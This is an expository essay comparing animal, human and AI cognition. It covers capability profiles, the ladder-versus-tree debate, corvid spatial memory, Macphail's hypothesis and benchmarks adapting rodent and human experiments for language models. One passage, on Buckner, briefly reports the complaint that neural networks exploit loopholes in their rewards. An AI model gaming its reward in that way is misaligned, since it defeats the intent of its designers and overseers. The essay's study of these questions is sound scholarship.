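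Prunty and colleagues used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, to rate the questions that test language models. This looks circular, but they reply that the raters only apply rubrics written by human experts. They dropped two of their original 18 capabilities because the raters disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one capability often required another. The final dimensions therefore partly reflect which abilities the available questions could separate, and a different set of questions might have produced a different list.

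To apply the profiles, they asked 410 employees how much each capability mattered for various kinds of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and for 17 of them under every rule they tried for trading strengths against weaknesses. Under the cautious rule, it did not rank above Gemini 3 Flash, because Flash scored 5.06 to its 4.90 on integrating and controlling information, a difference well within the margin of error. A strict dominance rule can thus leave a pair unranked because of noise, so anyone who applies it to real scores should ignore differences too small to be reliable.

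### Cognition spaces

The profiles so far cover AI systems and people. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) also includes the rest of life and does not rank systems, although its co-authors Hochberg, Levin and Bennett have all proposed ways of ranking systems or comparing their efficiency. The paper borrows the idea of a morphospace from biology. A biologist chooses a few dimensions of form, plots the organisms that exist, and asks why some regions are crowded and others empty. Solé and colleagues do the same for cognition, which they define broadly as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information.

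| Space | Axes | Examples | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems without neurons | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, role of development | Bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown tissues | Clusters with large empty regions between them |
| Systems with neurons, and artificial agents | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Insect colonies, fish schools, humans, robots | Organisms spread widely along the agency axis, while artificial systems cluster at the low end |
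| Pairs of humans and AI systems | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | Early chatbots, voice assistants, language models | Language models have recently filled a region that was nearly empty |

The boundaries are loose. The first space includes a nematode worm to mark its limit, even though the worm has neurons. The main text gives the third space the axes in the table, but the diagram's caption replaces human control with the complexity of the human's own cognition. These two axes are quite different, because a very intelligent person may have little control over an AI system.

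The most striking pattern is the agency gap in the second space. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment so as to keep itself going. Their formula is

agency = |∂J/∂π|

where J is how far the system is expected to stay from breakdown over some period, and π is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Agency is high if a change in policy would greatly alter the system's prospects. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. A computer program usually continues to exist whatever it does, and its owners can copy, pause or restart it.

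By this definition, agency depends on a system's circumstances as well as its abilities. An engineer could raise a program's agency by arranging to delete it whenever it fails, without making it any more capable. Organisms and most machines do differ in agency, but this difference is not evidence that machines are less intelligent.

Solé and colleagues think the empty regions are informative. A region may be empty because evolution's particular history never led there, because physical constraints rule it out, or because engineers lack the methods to build anything there. For systems without neurons, they argue that the gaps show what has not yet evolved or been built, not what is impossible, and they expect hybrids of living tissue and machinery to fill some of them. The third space supports their caution, since its region of complex AI and rich conversation stayed nearly empty until language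 models arrived.

A fourth explanation is that a gap comes from how the diagram was drawn. Solé and colleagues place systems relative to one another and say that the first space is not metric. As on any ordinal scale, stretching part of an axis would widen a gap and compressing it would close one, even though the facts stayed the same. Claims about which combinations exist are more reliable. If no known machine has both high computational complexity and the agency of an animal, rescaling the axes does not change that.

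The spaces also do not profile all systems on the same axes. The slime mould belongs to the first space and the child to the second, and computational complexity is the only axis those two spaces share. The language model appears in the third, as one half of a pair. Comparing the slime mould with the child would require a new set of axes that suits both.

### Abilities that people lack

Profiles based on human abilities leave out whatever humans cannot do. A list of human faculties would not include a bat's ability to catch insects in the dark by echolocation. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give two examples from machines, sensing distance with lasers and generating images directly. Some human abilities are missing too. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory domains of the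 theory they started from. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors, but the two are hard to separate in a dog following a scent.

The abilities a profile should include depend on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can do office work doesn't need a score for smell. A designer of cooking robots might, and Burnell and colleagues mention cooking as a job for which smell, touch and a sense of temperature could be useful. A biologist comparing species of bats needs to include echolocation but can leave out calculus. Each of these profiles is incomplete but can still serve its purpose.

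Defining abilities by what they achieve also helps to compare different systems. "Locating objects in the dark" applies to a bat that uses echoes, a car that uses lasers and a person who feels along a wall. Language models receive text directly, without having to see letters on a page, which no human can do. Burnell and colleagues apply this approach to text by suggesting that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, which makes the comparison about comprehension.

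Even with broad definitions, someone has to decide how many kinds of achievement to list. A definite purpose makes this easy, but a neutral scale for all organisms and machines has none. Its makers could adopt the interests of one group, most likely humans, or try to list every ability that any system has. A complete list would leave almost every pair unranked, since even the slime mould is better than the child at living on rotting wood.

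## The case that no common scale exists

Some critics of common scales think the problems begin before anyone lists abilities or chooses weights. Their arguments do not all lead to the same conclusion. An argument against ranking may still allow comparison. A botanist can compare an oak and a cactus for height, lifespan and water use without supposing that either is superior. To rule out comparison too, a critic has to show that two systems share nothing that one could sensibly measure.

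### Ladders and trees

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists wrote about living animals as if they were ranked on a ladder. In 1958, for example, the influential learning researcher Harry Harlow expected animals' success on increasingly hard problems to roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale" (quoted in Marino, 2024).

Results that M. E. Bitterman published in 1965 seemed to fit this picture. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes the two tasks. In serial reversal, an animal learns that one of two options brings food, and then the experimenter keeps swapping them. Rats almost always get better at coping with the swaps. Bitterman at first concluded that goldfish never do, but he later retracted this. In probability learning, both options are rewarded, but one more often. Each task had a spatial and a visual version, which made four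 tests. Monkeys and rats behaved in a "ratlike" way on all four, pigeons on three, turtles on two and goldfish on none. Bitterman wrote of new forms of behaviour appearing "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that animals do not form a single scale from lower to higher. The idea was left over from the old scale of nature, which biologists had replaced with a branching tree. Every living species is at the tip of a branch, and none is the ancestor of another. The last common ancestor of goldfish and rats was neither a goldfish nor a rat, and both lineages have kept changing since. Differences among goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys therefore can't show the steps by which intelligence evolved. Hodos and Campbell concluded that comparative psychology had no theory and was comparing animals for the sake of comparing them.

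Macphail accepts the point about descent but thinks Bitterman had a good reason for the experiments. Many psychologists believed that animals' intellects did not differ in kind, and one clear difference between any two species would have refuted that view. Such a difference would also be evidence about how learning works. If rats and goldfish both learn simple associations but only rats improve with repeated reversals, then rats must use some further mechanism. Neither use of the results requires ranking species on a single scale.

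Those who defend ranking animals as "higher" and "lower" usually appeal to grades, which are groups of species that have reached a similar level in some respect, whatever their ancestry. A clade, by contrast, consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Crows are more closely related to crocodiles than to monkeys, but a classification by problem-solving might group them with monkeys.

Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, defends this approach, citing Gilbert Gottlieb's view that comparative psychology does have a theory, which is the classification of behaviour by grade independently of descent. Even the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who disliked the idea of evolutionary progress, called a series running from fish to humans valid and valuable despite its "inevitably subjective basis". Greenberg adds that rodents can indicate whether a drug is toxic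 to people, even though the two are only distantly related. That example supports comparing species more than ranking them, because rodents are useful when their reactions predict ours, whatever their rank.

Subjectivity is a more serious problem than Greenberg allows. In 1968 Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla proposed five levels of behaviour and put all primates in the top one. Greenberg divides that level into three, for primates without language, apes that use language, and humans. All the new divisions fall among our closest relatives, as one would expect if an interest in humans had guided the choice.

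According to Macphail, grades could reveal evolutionary history as well only if every lineage added the same abilities in the same order, each depending on the ones before. Otherwise, a species that solved more problems than another could reasonably be called more intelligent, but we could learn nothing about its ancestors from the less successful species.

An evolutionary tree can still contain something like a ladder. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) imagines an ability that appears early and a second that appears later, perhaps several times, but only on branches that already have the first. Unless the first ability is later lost, every species with the second also has the first. Learning may be a real example. Going by a 2013 survey of invertebrates, all the animals known to learn from the results of their own actions belong to groups that can also learn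 that one event predicts another, while many animals are known to do only the latter. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that an ability may be unreported just because nobody has run the right experiment.

Hodos and Campbell's argument therefore shows that ranking living species by ability does not reveal their evolutionary history. A goldfish does not represent the rat's ancestors, whatever the goldfish scores. But the argument does not rule out comparing species or ranking them by their present abilities. It also has little force against including machines, since nobody treats a language model as an ancestor of any species.

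### Food-storing birds

Even a ranking of present abilities assumes that animals have more or less of the same general ability. R. B. Lockard rejected that assumption in 1971. In a passage that Macphail quotes, he described what psychologists had called intelligence as "an aggregate of special abilities", each evolved in response to some problem in a species' surroundings.

Birds of the crow family are a good test. Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays survive the winter and early spring largely on pine seeds that they have buried, while western scrub jays and Mexican jays depend on buried seeds much less. If spatial memory is an adaptation to this way of life, the more dependent species should have more of it. Olson (1995), in *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, notes that earlier tests of spatial memory had shown this pattern. Other spatial tasks give a different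 order:

| Task | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food they have buried themselves | Nutcrackers, pinyon jays | Scrub jays |
| Learning an open-room maze (1994) | Nutcrackers, pinyon jays | Scrub jays, Mexican jays |
| Remembering changing and fixed locations in an open-room maze (2000) | Pinyon jays, scrub jays | Nutcrackers, jackdaws |
| Judging distances on a screen (2005) | Pinyon jays, scrub jays | Nutcrackers |

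The third row comes from *A comparison of four corvid species in a working and reference memory task* (Gould-Beierle, 2000), which used a maze where some locations varied from trial to trial and others stayed the same. Nutcrackers ended up in the weaker group with jackdaws, which don't store food. Although the two mazes looked much alike, they produced opposite orders for nutcrackers and scrub jays, so anyone who had run only one would have been confident of an order that the other contradicted.

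For the last row, Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, had birds judge the distance between two landmarks on a computer screen. All three species could tell apart arrangements that differed by 20 millimetres, but scrub jays and pinyon jays made sharper distinctions than nutcrackers. So finer perception of distance does not explain why nutcrackers recover their seeds more accurately. Their advantage probably lies in some part of memory that the 2000 maze did not test.

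Specialisation prevents some rankings but not all. The cautious rule described earlier does not rank nutcrackers against scrub jays, because each does better on some tasks. But pinyon jays are in the better group on every task, so they rank above scrub jays, as far as these broad groupings show.

Researchers can also learn from comparing species without ranking them. *Sex Differences in Spatial Memory in Brown-Headed Cowbirds* describes earlier work with black-capped chickadees, which store food, and dark-eyed juncos, which do not. The chickadees did better on a touchscreen task about locations than on one about colours, while the juncos did equally well on both. If the colour task had been harder, the juncos should have found it harder too. The result is about how each species' performance varied between tasks, and either species could have the higher total score. The review *Adding the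 neuro to cognition* makes a similar point about this whole line of research, which was not about whether food-storing birds were "smarter".

An animal's way of life does not reliably predict its scores, though. Male brown-headed cowbirds did better than females on the touchscreen task for spatial memory. One would expect the opposite, because the females search for other birds' nests to lay their eggs in. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* points out that most research on spatial memory in food-storing animals has taken place in captivity. It is therefore less clear how these scores relate to storing food in the wild.

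One answer to Lockard is to write the niche into the measure, as Hochberg's idea of an intelligence niche suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nutcracker scores 9 for remembering locations and 4 for learning from other birds, and that a jackdaw scores 3 and 8. A tester could weight each ability by how much it matters to the species:

| Weights (locations, other birds) | Nutcracker | Jackdaw |
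|---|---|---|
| Nutcracker's niche (0.8, 0.2) | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Jackdaw's niche (0.1, 0.9) | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Each bird outscores the other by a wide margin in its own niche, which is informative. But if the tester judges each by its own weights, the scores are 8.0 and 7.5, and this small difference means very little because the two totals measure different things, roughly how well each bird is equipped for its own life. Most species that have survived for long should do fairly well on such a measure. Weighting abilities by niche therefore makes comparisons fairer, but they no longer show which animal is more intelligent.

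Macphail, who suspects that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intellect at all, replies that two species in different niches may still solve some problems by the same means, and that only experiments can show whether they do. Every niche contains causes and effects, for example, so a general ability to learn which events lead to which would be useful in all of them. Bitterman dismissed the evidence on Lockard's side as "a few half-digested findings".

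The bird studies are strong evidence against a single ranking of species by intelligence, though they do not settle how much of cognitive ability is general and how much is specialised. They cannot be evidence against comparing species, because researchers discovered the specialisations by giving different species the same tasks.

### One word, several abilities

The birds all seemed to use spatial memory, but researchers apply that term to various memory systems. If one term covers several abilities within one family of birds, it may cover many more when applied to a crow, a slime mould and a language model.

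In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), the philosopher Carrie Figdor proposes that psychologists decide what counts as the same ability the way biologists decide what counts as the same body part. She distinguishes a character, which is a trait that biologists define across species, such as the canine tooth, from a phenotype, which is one species' version of it. A narwhal's tusk looks and works nothing like a human canine, but both are versions of the same character, because biologists identify that character by features such as its position in the jaw and how it develops. Two traits may also do the same job without being the same character.

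On this view, an animal's ability is not less than fully developed because it differs from ours, just as other animals' skulls are not less than full-fledged because they differ from a cat's. A species either has a trait or lacks it, and each species' history and way of life explain why its version differs from others. Particular quantities can still be measured. A narwhal's tusk is far longer than a human canine, for example, but the difference in length doesn't make the canine any less a tooth.

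Experiments found that scrub jays can recall what food they stored, where, and when, but whether this counts as episodic memory, or memory for past events, depends on the definition. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the concept, held that it requires a kind of awareness of one's own past that only humans have. Nicola Clayton and James Russell suggested instead that the essential element is a viewpoint, meaning that the animal recalls the event from where it stood at the time. Jays might then have episodic memory in their own way. Tulving's definition excludes jays in advance, whereas experiments could help show whether they meet Clayton and Russell's, although it is hard to test what a jay's recollection is like.

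Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, opposes crediting plants, bacteria and people with the same ability whenever one abstract description fits them all. Behaviour evolves together with bodies, she argues, so a claim that an ability stayed the same through every major change in the structure of living things needs its own evidence. She does accept some comparisons between distant relatives, and shared characters need not come from a common ancestor. She discusses the praying mantis, which evolved three-dimensional vision separately from mammals. Biologists responded by reconsidering which features of human vision belong in the general definition.

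Machines have no place on the tree of life. A developer may build one AI model out of another, which gives the models a lineage of sorts, but it does not connect them to crows. Figdor (2023), in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, compares three ways of defining cognitive abilities, and they give a machine very different treatment:

| Basis of the definition | What counts as memory | A language model |
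|---|---|---|
| Human abilities | What people do when they remember | Has at best an imitation or a lesser version |
| Information processing and feedback | Any internal change, caused by experience, that alters later responses | Can have memory in the full sense |
| Evolutionary history | A character with versions in different species | Falls outside the scheme |

The evolutionary approach cannot determine whether a language model has memory, because the evidence it relies on, such as relatedness and shared development, does not exist for machines. Putting organisms and machines on one scale therefore requires defining abilities by what they do. Figdor regards this as a legitimate research programme and leaves open how it relates to the evolutionary one. Biological memory might be a special case of memory in the broader sense, or the details that the broader definition leaves out might prove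 essential.

The broad definition covers people, scrub jays and many machines, but it does not distinguish recalling a particular morning from any other lasting effect of experience, which is a problem for any scale. A tester can narrow the definition, for instance by requiring a system to report what happened, where and when. Each added requirement makes the comparison more interesting but excludes more systems.

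The best defence of functional definitions is that they can predict behaviour. An anatomist groups a bat's wing with a dolphin's flipper because both are forelimbs, while an aircraft engineer groups it with an aeroplane's wing because the same principles of lift apply to both. Both groupings are valid, but the engineer's helps to predict what will fly. Similarly, "memory for locations" is a useful term for both crows and computer programs if, in each, a high score on some tasks predicts success on new ones. If a program remembers locations on a map but fails as soon as someone rotates the map, while a crow copes, using the same term for both obscures a difference between them.

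Because crows share ancestry, the behavior of other crows is a reasonable guide to where a newly tested species will succeed and fail. Testers have no such guide for a new kind of machine, so they have to check their predictions case by case. Figdor's argument undermines the assumption that equal scores reveal the same ability. It would rule out any comparison of abilities between organisms and machines only if shared evolutionary standards were the sole way to define an ability, and Figdor does not claim that. Even then, researchers could compare how well the two perform.

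### A word made for people

"Intelligence" may be harder to put on a common scale than "memory", because people formed the concept by thinking about one another. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, summarises a 2020 review of forty years of research in comparative psychology. The review found that researchers often overvalue abilities that resemble ours and assume that skills go together in animals as they do in people. A scale built on those habits would put humans at the top regardless of the data.

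Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, report broad agreement that human-centred categories such as "attention" and "memory" need revision, but no agreement on how much. The most radical critics base their case on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a living human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees, hears or is conscious. If the same holds for intelligence, the sentence "the slime mould is less intelligent than the crow" has no clear meaning, and testing cannot give it one. If this argument works, it rules out any comparison of intelligence between very different systems, including ranking them.

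This argument would probably also count against other concepts that began with humans but apply more widely. People learned the word "see" from human cases, but Figdor points out that biologists do not treat animal vision as an approximation to ours. An animal can have its own kind of vision and go blind by losing it. Similarly, the concept of temperature began with what felt hot or cold to human skin, and thermometers later extended it to things nobody could touch.

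But the proposed measures of intelligence do not agree with one another as different thermometers largely did. The search-efficiency score, for instance, puts binary search above an amoeba, while a definition that stresses adaptability would reverse the order. Temperature was also part of laws that predicted how gases expand and when water boils. Until some measure of intelligence similarly predicts how crows, children and language models will do on tasks it did not include, there is only a weak case for calling a single total score "intelligence".

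Terms narrower than "intelligence" are easier to defend, because each can be judged separately. A tester can measure how long a crow and a computer program each remember a location, or how many examples each needs to learn a rule, without deciding what intelligence is. These comparisons still require tasks that are fair to both.

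## Can animals, people and AI systems take the same test?

A system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Bitterman listed several in 1965: the demands a task makes on an animal's senses and movements, how hungry the animal is, and how much it wants the reward. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes this list and shows that training procedures belong on it too. With people and machines, the wording of the instructions also matters.

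Small changes to a test can greatly affect how well animals do. In the trap-tube problem, an animal uses a tool to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Apes learned to do this much faster once experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away (Bastos and Taylor, 2020, *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*). Motivation can also affect results more than ability does. When experimenters gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging tasks, no chick was consistently better than the others, which suggests that the tasks mostly measured how motivated each chick was that day.

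The rule for ending an experiment can determine who scores higher. In *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans*, rats finished one of two visual tasks with better scores than people. The people had learned far faster, in a few tens of trials, but the experimenters let them stop once they were reliably above chance, so they had little opportunity to reach a high score.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo try to address such problems by separating the task from the interface, which is how a system receives the task and gives its answers. A universal test keeps the task the same and adapts the interface to each system. They suggest that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. For example, a drawing of a wooden maze has the same paths as the maze, but it shows the whole layout at once, while an animal in the maze has to discover the layout by walking.

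Nobody knows in advance which interface suits a new kind of system. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore define the result of a universal test as the best score the system achieves under many configurations. This reduces the risk of underrating an unfamiliar system because of an unsuitable interface, but a low score is never final because someone may still find a configuration that raises it.

### Macphail's hypothesis

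Macphail based a theory of animal intelligence on this difficulty. In 1985 he concluded that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, either qualitative (one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks) or quantitative (both have the mechanism, but one uses it more efficiently). He attributed the apparent differences to "contextual variables", Bitterman's name for factors like hunger and eyesight. He thought humans were the exception because only they have a specialised capacity for language.

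The reception was mostly hostile. One commentary called the hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". But later work on pigeons partly supported it.

In a matching task, a pigeon sees a sample, such as a circle, and then must peck whichever of two other shapes matches it. A bird can succeed by learning the rule "choose the same one", or by memorising whether to peck left or right for each display. Experimenters find out which it has done by switching to new stimuli, where memorised responses don't help. Monkeys passed this test after training with only two stimuli, but pigeons at first did not.

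Two changes to the training helped the pigeons. Experimenters made them peck the sample 20 times before the other shapes appeared, which probably made it clearer that they had to match it. They also trained the birds with three stimuli instead of two, which raised the number of displays to memorise from 4 to 12 and made learning the rule easier than memorising. Pigeons then did as well as monkeys with a new colour and a new shape. Both species failed with two new shapes, and this shared failure is better evidence of similarity than success alone would be.

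Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right about qualitative differences but wrong about quantitative ones. They think animals differ mainly in how carefully an experimenter must arrange the conditions for them to succeed, and that an animal that needs less help is more flexible. But how much help an animal needs depends on the procedure the experimenter starts with. If the standard procedure had suited pigeons, monkeys might have needed special training instead.

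Equal scores also don't guarantee the same ability. Statisticians address this problem with a condition called measurement invariance. Monkeys that have learned to touch five items in order respond more slowly to a pair when its two items are further apart in the list, as if they were running through the list. Pigeons don't slow down. They also did badly on pairs from the middle of the list until Colombo and Scarf mixed a few such pairs into the familiar task, after which all four birds did well. The birds evidently know the order, but their accuracy doesn't explain why their timing differs from the monkeys', so they may be using another method.

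Bastos and Taylor think Macphail was wrong about quantitative differences too, and their best evidence comes from a task in which animals look for hidden food. In the easier version, an animal watches food move behind one of several screens. In the harder version, the food is inside a container that passes behind the screens and comes out empty, so the animal has to work out where the food was left. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family pass the harder version, but four species of lemur pass only the easier one. The lemurs' success on the easier version shows that they want the food and can keep track of the screens, which rules out many contextual explanations of their failure on the harder one.

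They also argue that context can't explain everything. If it did, close relatives should get similar results, since they tend to have similar senses and bodies. Yet among birds, parrots succeed and ring doves fail, and among primates, apes succeed and lemurs fail.

A defender of Macphail could still reply that the harder version takes longer and requires more patience. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, suspects that the hypothesis can never be shown to be false, because nobody can be sure they have found the right conditions for every species. The hypothesis is therefore a poor description of animals, but it is still a useful warning against drawing conclusions from any single comparison.

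Results are harder to dismiss when an experiment compares how each species does on different versions of a task. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites work in which monkeys and apes sorted pictures faster when attending to a single feature was enough, while pigeons did not. Poor eyesight or a weak appetite would probably have slowed the pigeons on every version, so neither easily explains this difference.

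### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, wants AI researchers to take the same precautions. He calls ability "competence". He gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Psychologists suspected that the babies just had poor control of their hands, so they staged puppet shows for them in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, apparently surprised.

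A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar, and not only the vocal tract for speech.

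Firestone recommends giving machines human constraints, giving people machine constraints, and adapting the task to each. Human eyes see sharply only at the centre of the visual field, while an image-recognition program may receive a picture that is sharp all over. A tester could therefore blur the program's picture towards the edges. The program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels. One program labelled an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern "chainlink fence", but people who had to choose from the same list might also give some odd answers.

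*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites findings by Hu and Frank that incidental demands of a task can hide what a language model is able to do.

Testers can't always tell which limits they should remove. Giving someone a notebook can fairly remove the burden of remembering from an arithmetic test, but in a memory test it would remove the ability being tested. Firestone's approach therefore requires testers to define the ability before deciding which constraints are superficial. He is also asking whether machines process information as people do, which is a separate question from whether they are intelligent.

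The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more concerned that we judge other systems against an inflated picture of what people can do. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls this "anthropofabulation". Critics of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, complain that the networks need too much data, make bizarre mistakes, can't explain their decisions and exploit loopholes in their rewards. Buckner replies that people also make opaque decisions and exploit loopholes, and that they learn from more examples than we usually assume.

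His reply about data has to account for a large gap. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on 160,000 human games and then played more than 100 million against versions of itself. Lee cannot have played more than about 50,000 games in his life, or one for every 2,000 of AlphaGo's. The size of this gap, like the one between the child and the language model, depends on what counts as experience.

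The general warning is sound, and it applies to researchers who study language models. They often take a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, but don't take its success as proof that it has one. They have some reason to be cautious, since people readily see human qualities in other things. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of a monkey's "smile", which expresses terror. The best protection against both mistakes is to give people the same test and use their actual scores, errors included, as the standard.

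### Two self-control tasks for 36 species

*The evolution of self control* (MacLean et al., 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, lemurs, dogs, elephants and several birds. One of its two tasks began as a test for babies. In the 1950s, the psychologist Jean Piaget repeatedly put a toy under one box, then moved it to another in full view. Babies under ten months kept searching under the first box, according to National Geographic's *This is how you study the evolution of animal intelligence*. MacLean and colleagues used food instead of a toy. In the other task, animals learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then switched to a transparent one, and animals that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the cylinder's wall.

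Species with larger brains scored higher, and absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores. Among primates, species with more varied diets also scored higher, but social group size made little difference.

Giving every species the same tasks, as MacLean and colleagues did, may not be fair. In one task, an animal has to watch a human hand to follow food between hiding places. Bastos and Taylor report that New Caledonian crows did badly on it until experimenters gave them practice at tracking hands, and then did about as well as great apes. The untrained crows' low scores were apparently due more to unfamiliarity with people than to poor self-control.

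With three containers, an animal that chose at random would be right a third of the time. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, only monkeys and apes did reliably better than that. The pattern of errors also matters, because failure shows a lack of self-control only if the animal knows where the food went but can't resist its old habit. Such an animal should keep returning to the first container, while one that has lost track of the food should also try the container that never held any.

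The link with brain size looks weaker now that more birds have taken the cylinder test. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these birds matched great apes despite their far smaller brains. The link with diet is also uncertain, since *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which pheasants that did worse on such tasks ate a wider variety of food.

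There is also some doubt about what the tasks measure. "Self-control" can mean holding back a movement, as in the cylinder task, or giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praises the size of the data set but denies that it gives insight into how self-control evolved. Parrots are a good reason to keep the two meanings separate. They are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward, yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* asks whether the cylinder task is a poor measure for them. Even among dogs, those that do well on one test of restraint don't reliably do well on another. The study is therefore good evidence of how these species behave in two particular situations, but much weaker evidence for ranking them by self-control.

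### Animal experiments for machines

A computer program cannot reach into a cylinder, so testers have to simulate the apparatus. Animal-AI does this in a three-dimensional world built with a video-game engine. It contains dozens of tests based on animal research, and both learning programs and children have tried them. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) notes that the tests do not closely follow particular rodent experiments. Their scores are therefore hard to compare with published results for animals. A child and a program can be compared on the same level, but the child has years of experience with solid objects, while the program may have encountered only simulated ones.

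For his own tests, Bugaud turned nine rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters, on which a language model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. He tells the model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible. He also gives it general advice, such as repeating whatever earned a reward, but does not reveal the goal. The model can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

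| Experiment | What a rodent does | What changes in the text version | Estimated rodent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | Swims to a platform hidden under the water | A symbol on the map marks the platform | 85% |
| Radial arm maze | Collects food from four of eight arms without going back to any | No smells, and no explicit penalty for going back | 70% |
| Lever pressing | Presses the correct lever for food | A number replaces the food, and there is no hunger | 90% |
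| Shuttle box | Changes compartments at a signal to avoid a shock | Text replaces the signal, and a negative number replaces the shock | 70% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded on 98% of trials at lever pressing, a form of instrumental conditioning (learning which action brings a reward). It scored 0% in the radial arm maze, where no other downloadable model in the study scored above 10%. Companies' leading models mostly closed this gap. With the same maps and space for notes, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. GPT-4.1 still scored 0%, largely because it repeatedly stayed in place.

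The Claude models succeeded in the text maze, so it is solvable, but it is unclear why the other models failed. They may be unable to keep track of where they have been, or they may handle this format badly. The format does affect scores, since one smaller Qwen model scored from 20% to 57% overall, depending on the wording of its instructions, how many past moves it could see and how many moves it made at a time. Bugaud therefore describes the results as scores for a model together with its interface.

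Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7% over all nine tasks, against 78.9% for rodents. This lead is uncertain because no rodent took these tests. Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves, converting measures such as the length of a swim into success or failure, and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. The figures also favour the rodents, because they describe animals after as many as 30 training sessions, while the models started without any practice on the task.

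The scoring, however, favours the models. Each model saw every task in three kinds of view, and its score for the task is the best of the three. This follows Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's principle of looking for the most suitable interface, but with only ten trials per view, luck also raises the score. A model with a true success rate of 50% in every view would get a best score of about 63% on average. Bugaud reports that using only the standard view lowers the overall scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%. Overall, it seems to do about as well as rodents are estimated to do.

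Some text versions measure the original abilities better than others. The text version of the water maze probably does not measure the same ability as the original, because a rat has to remember where the hidden platform is, while a model can read its position off the map. A simple route-finding program that does this succeeds every time. The radial arm maze keeps more of the original problem, since the model still has to keep track of the arms it has visited.

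Lever pressing keeps the link between action and reward, but succeeding at it requires very little. Bugaud also tested a program based on Q-learning, the simple method that matched university researchers in the 2011 prototype test. The program scored 98% at lever pressing and 100% in the shuttle box, but 0% in every maze.

Most of the leading models scored only 10 to 40% in the shuttle box, although one downloadable model reached 95%. Bugaud suspects that the low scorers were too cautious about acting early on. Their scores probably don't mean that they cannot learn to avoid something unpleasant, especially since a negative number may not matter to a model as a shock matters to a rat.

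### Human experiments for language models

Psychological experiments on people are easier to adapt, because many already consist of text and pictures. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning about objects, causes, other people's minds and moral blame. They rewrote each experiment in a common format that produces both a web page for people and a matching prompt for a model, and a researcher checked the result against the original. They then gave the experiments to 50 models.

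Most of the questions have no correct answer. For example, participants might rate how much each of two people is to blame for an accident they both contributed to. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how closely the models' average answers followed the human averages, using R², the square of the correlation between the two. R² is 1 if the answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

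| Material | Best model | One half of the people compared with the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The last column, which is statistically corrected for the smaller groups, is the kind of standard Buckner would want because it accounts for how much people disagree. It may be slightly too demanding. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 on the same 15. That gap is still large, so errors in converting the experiments probably do not explain it.

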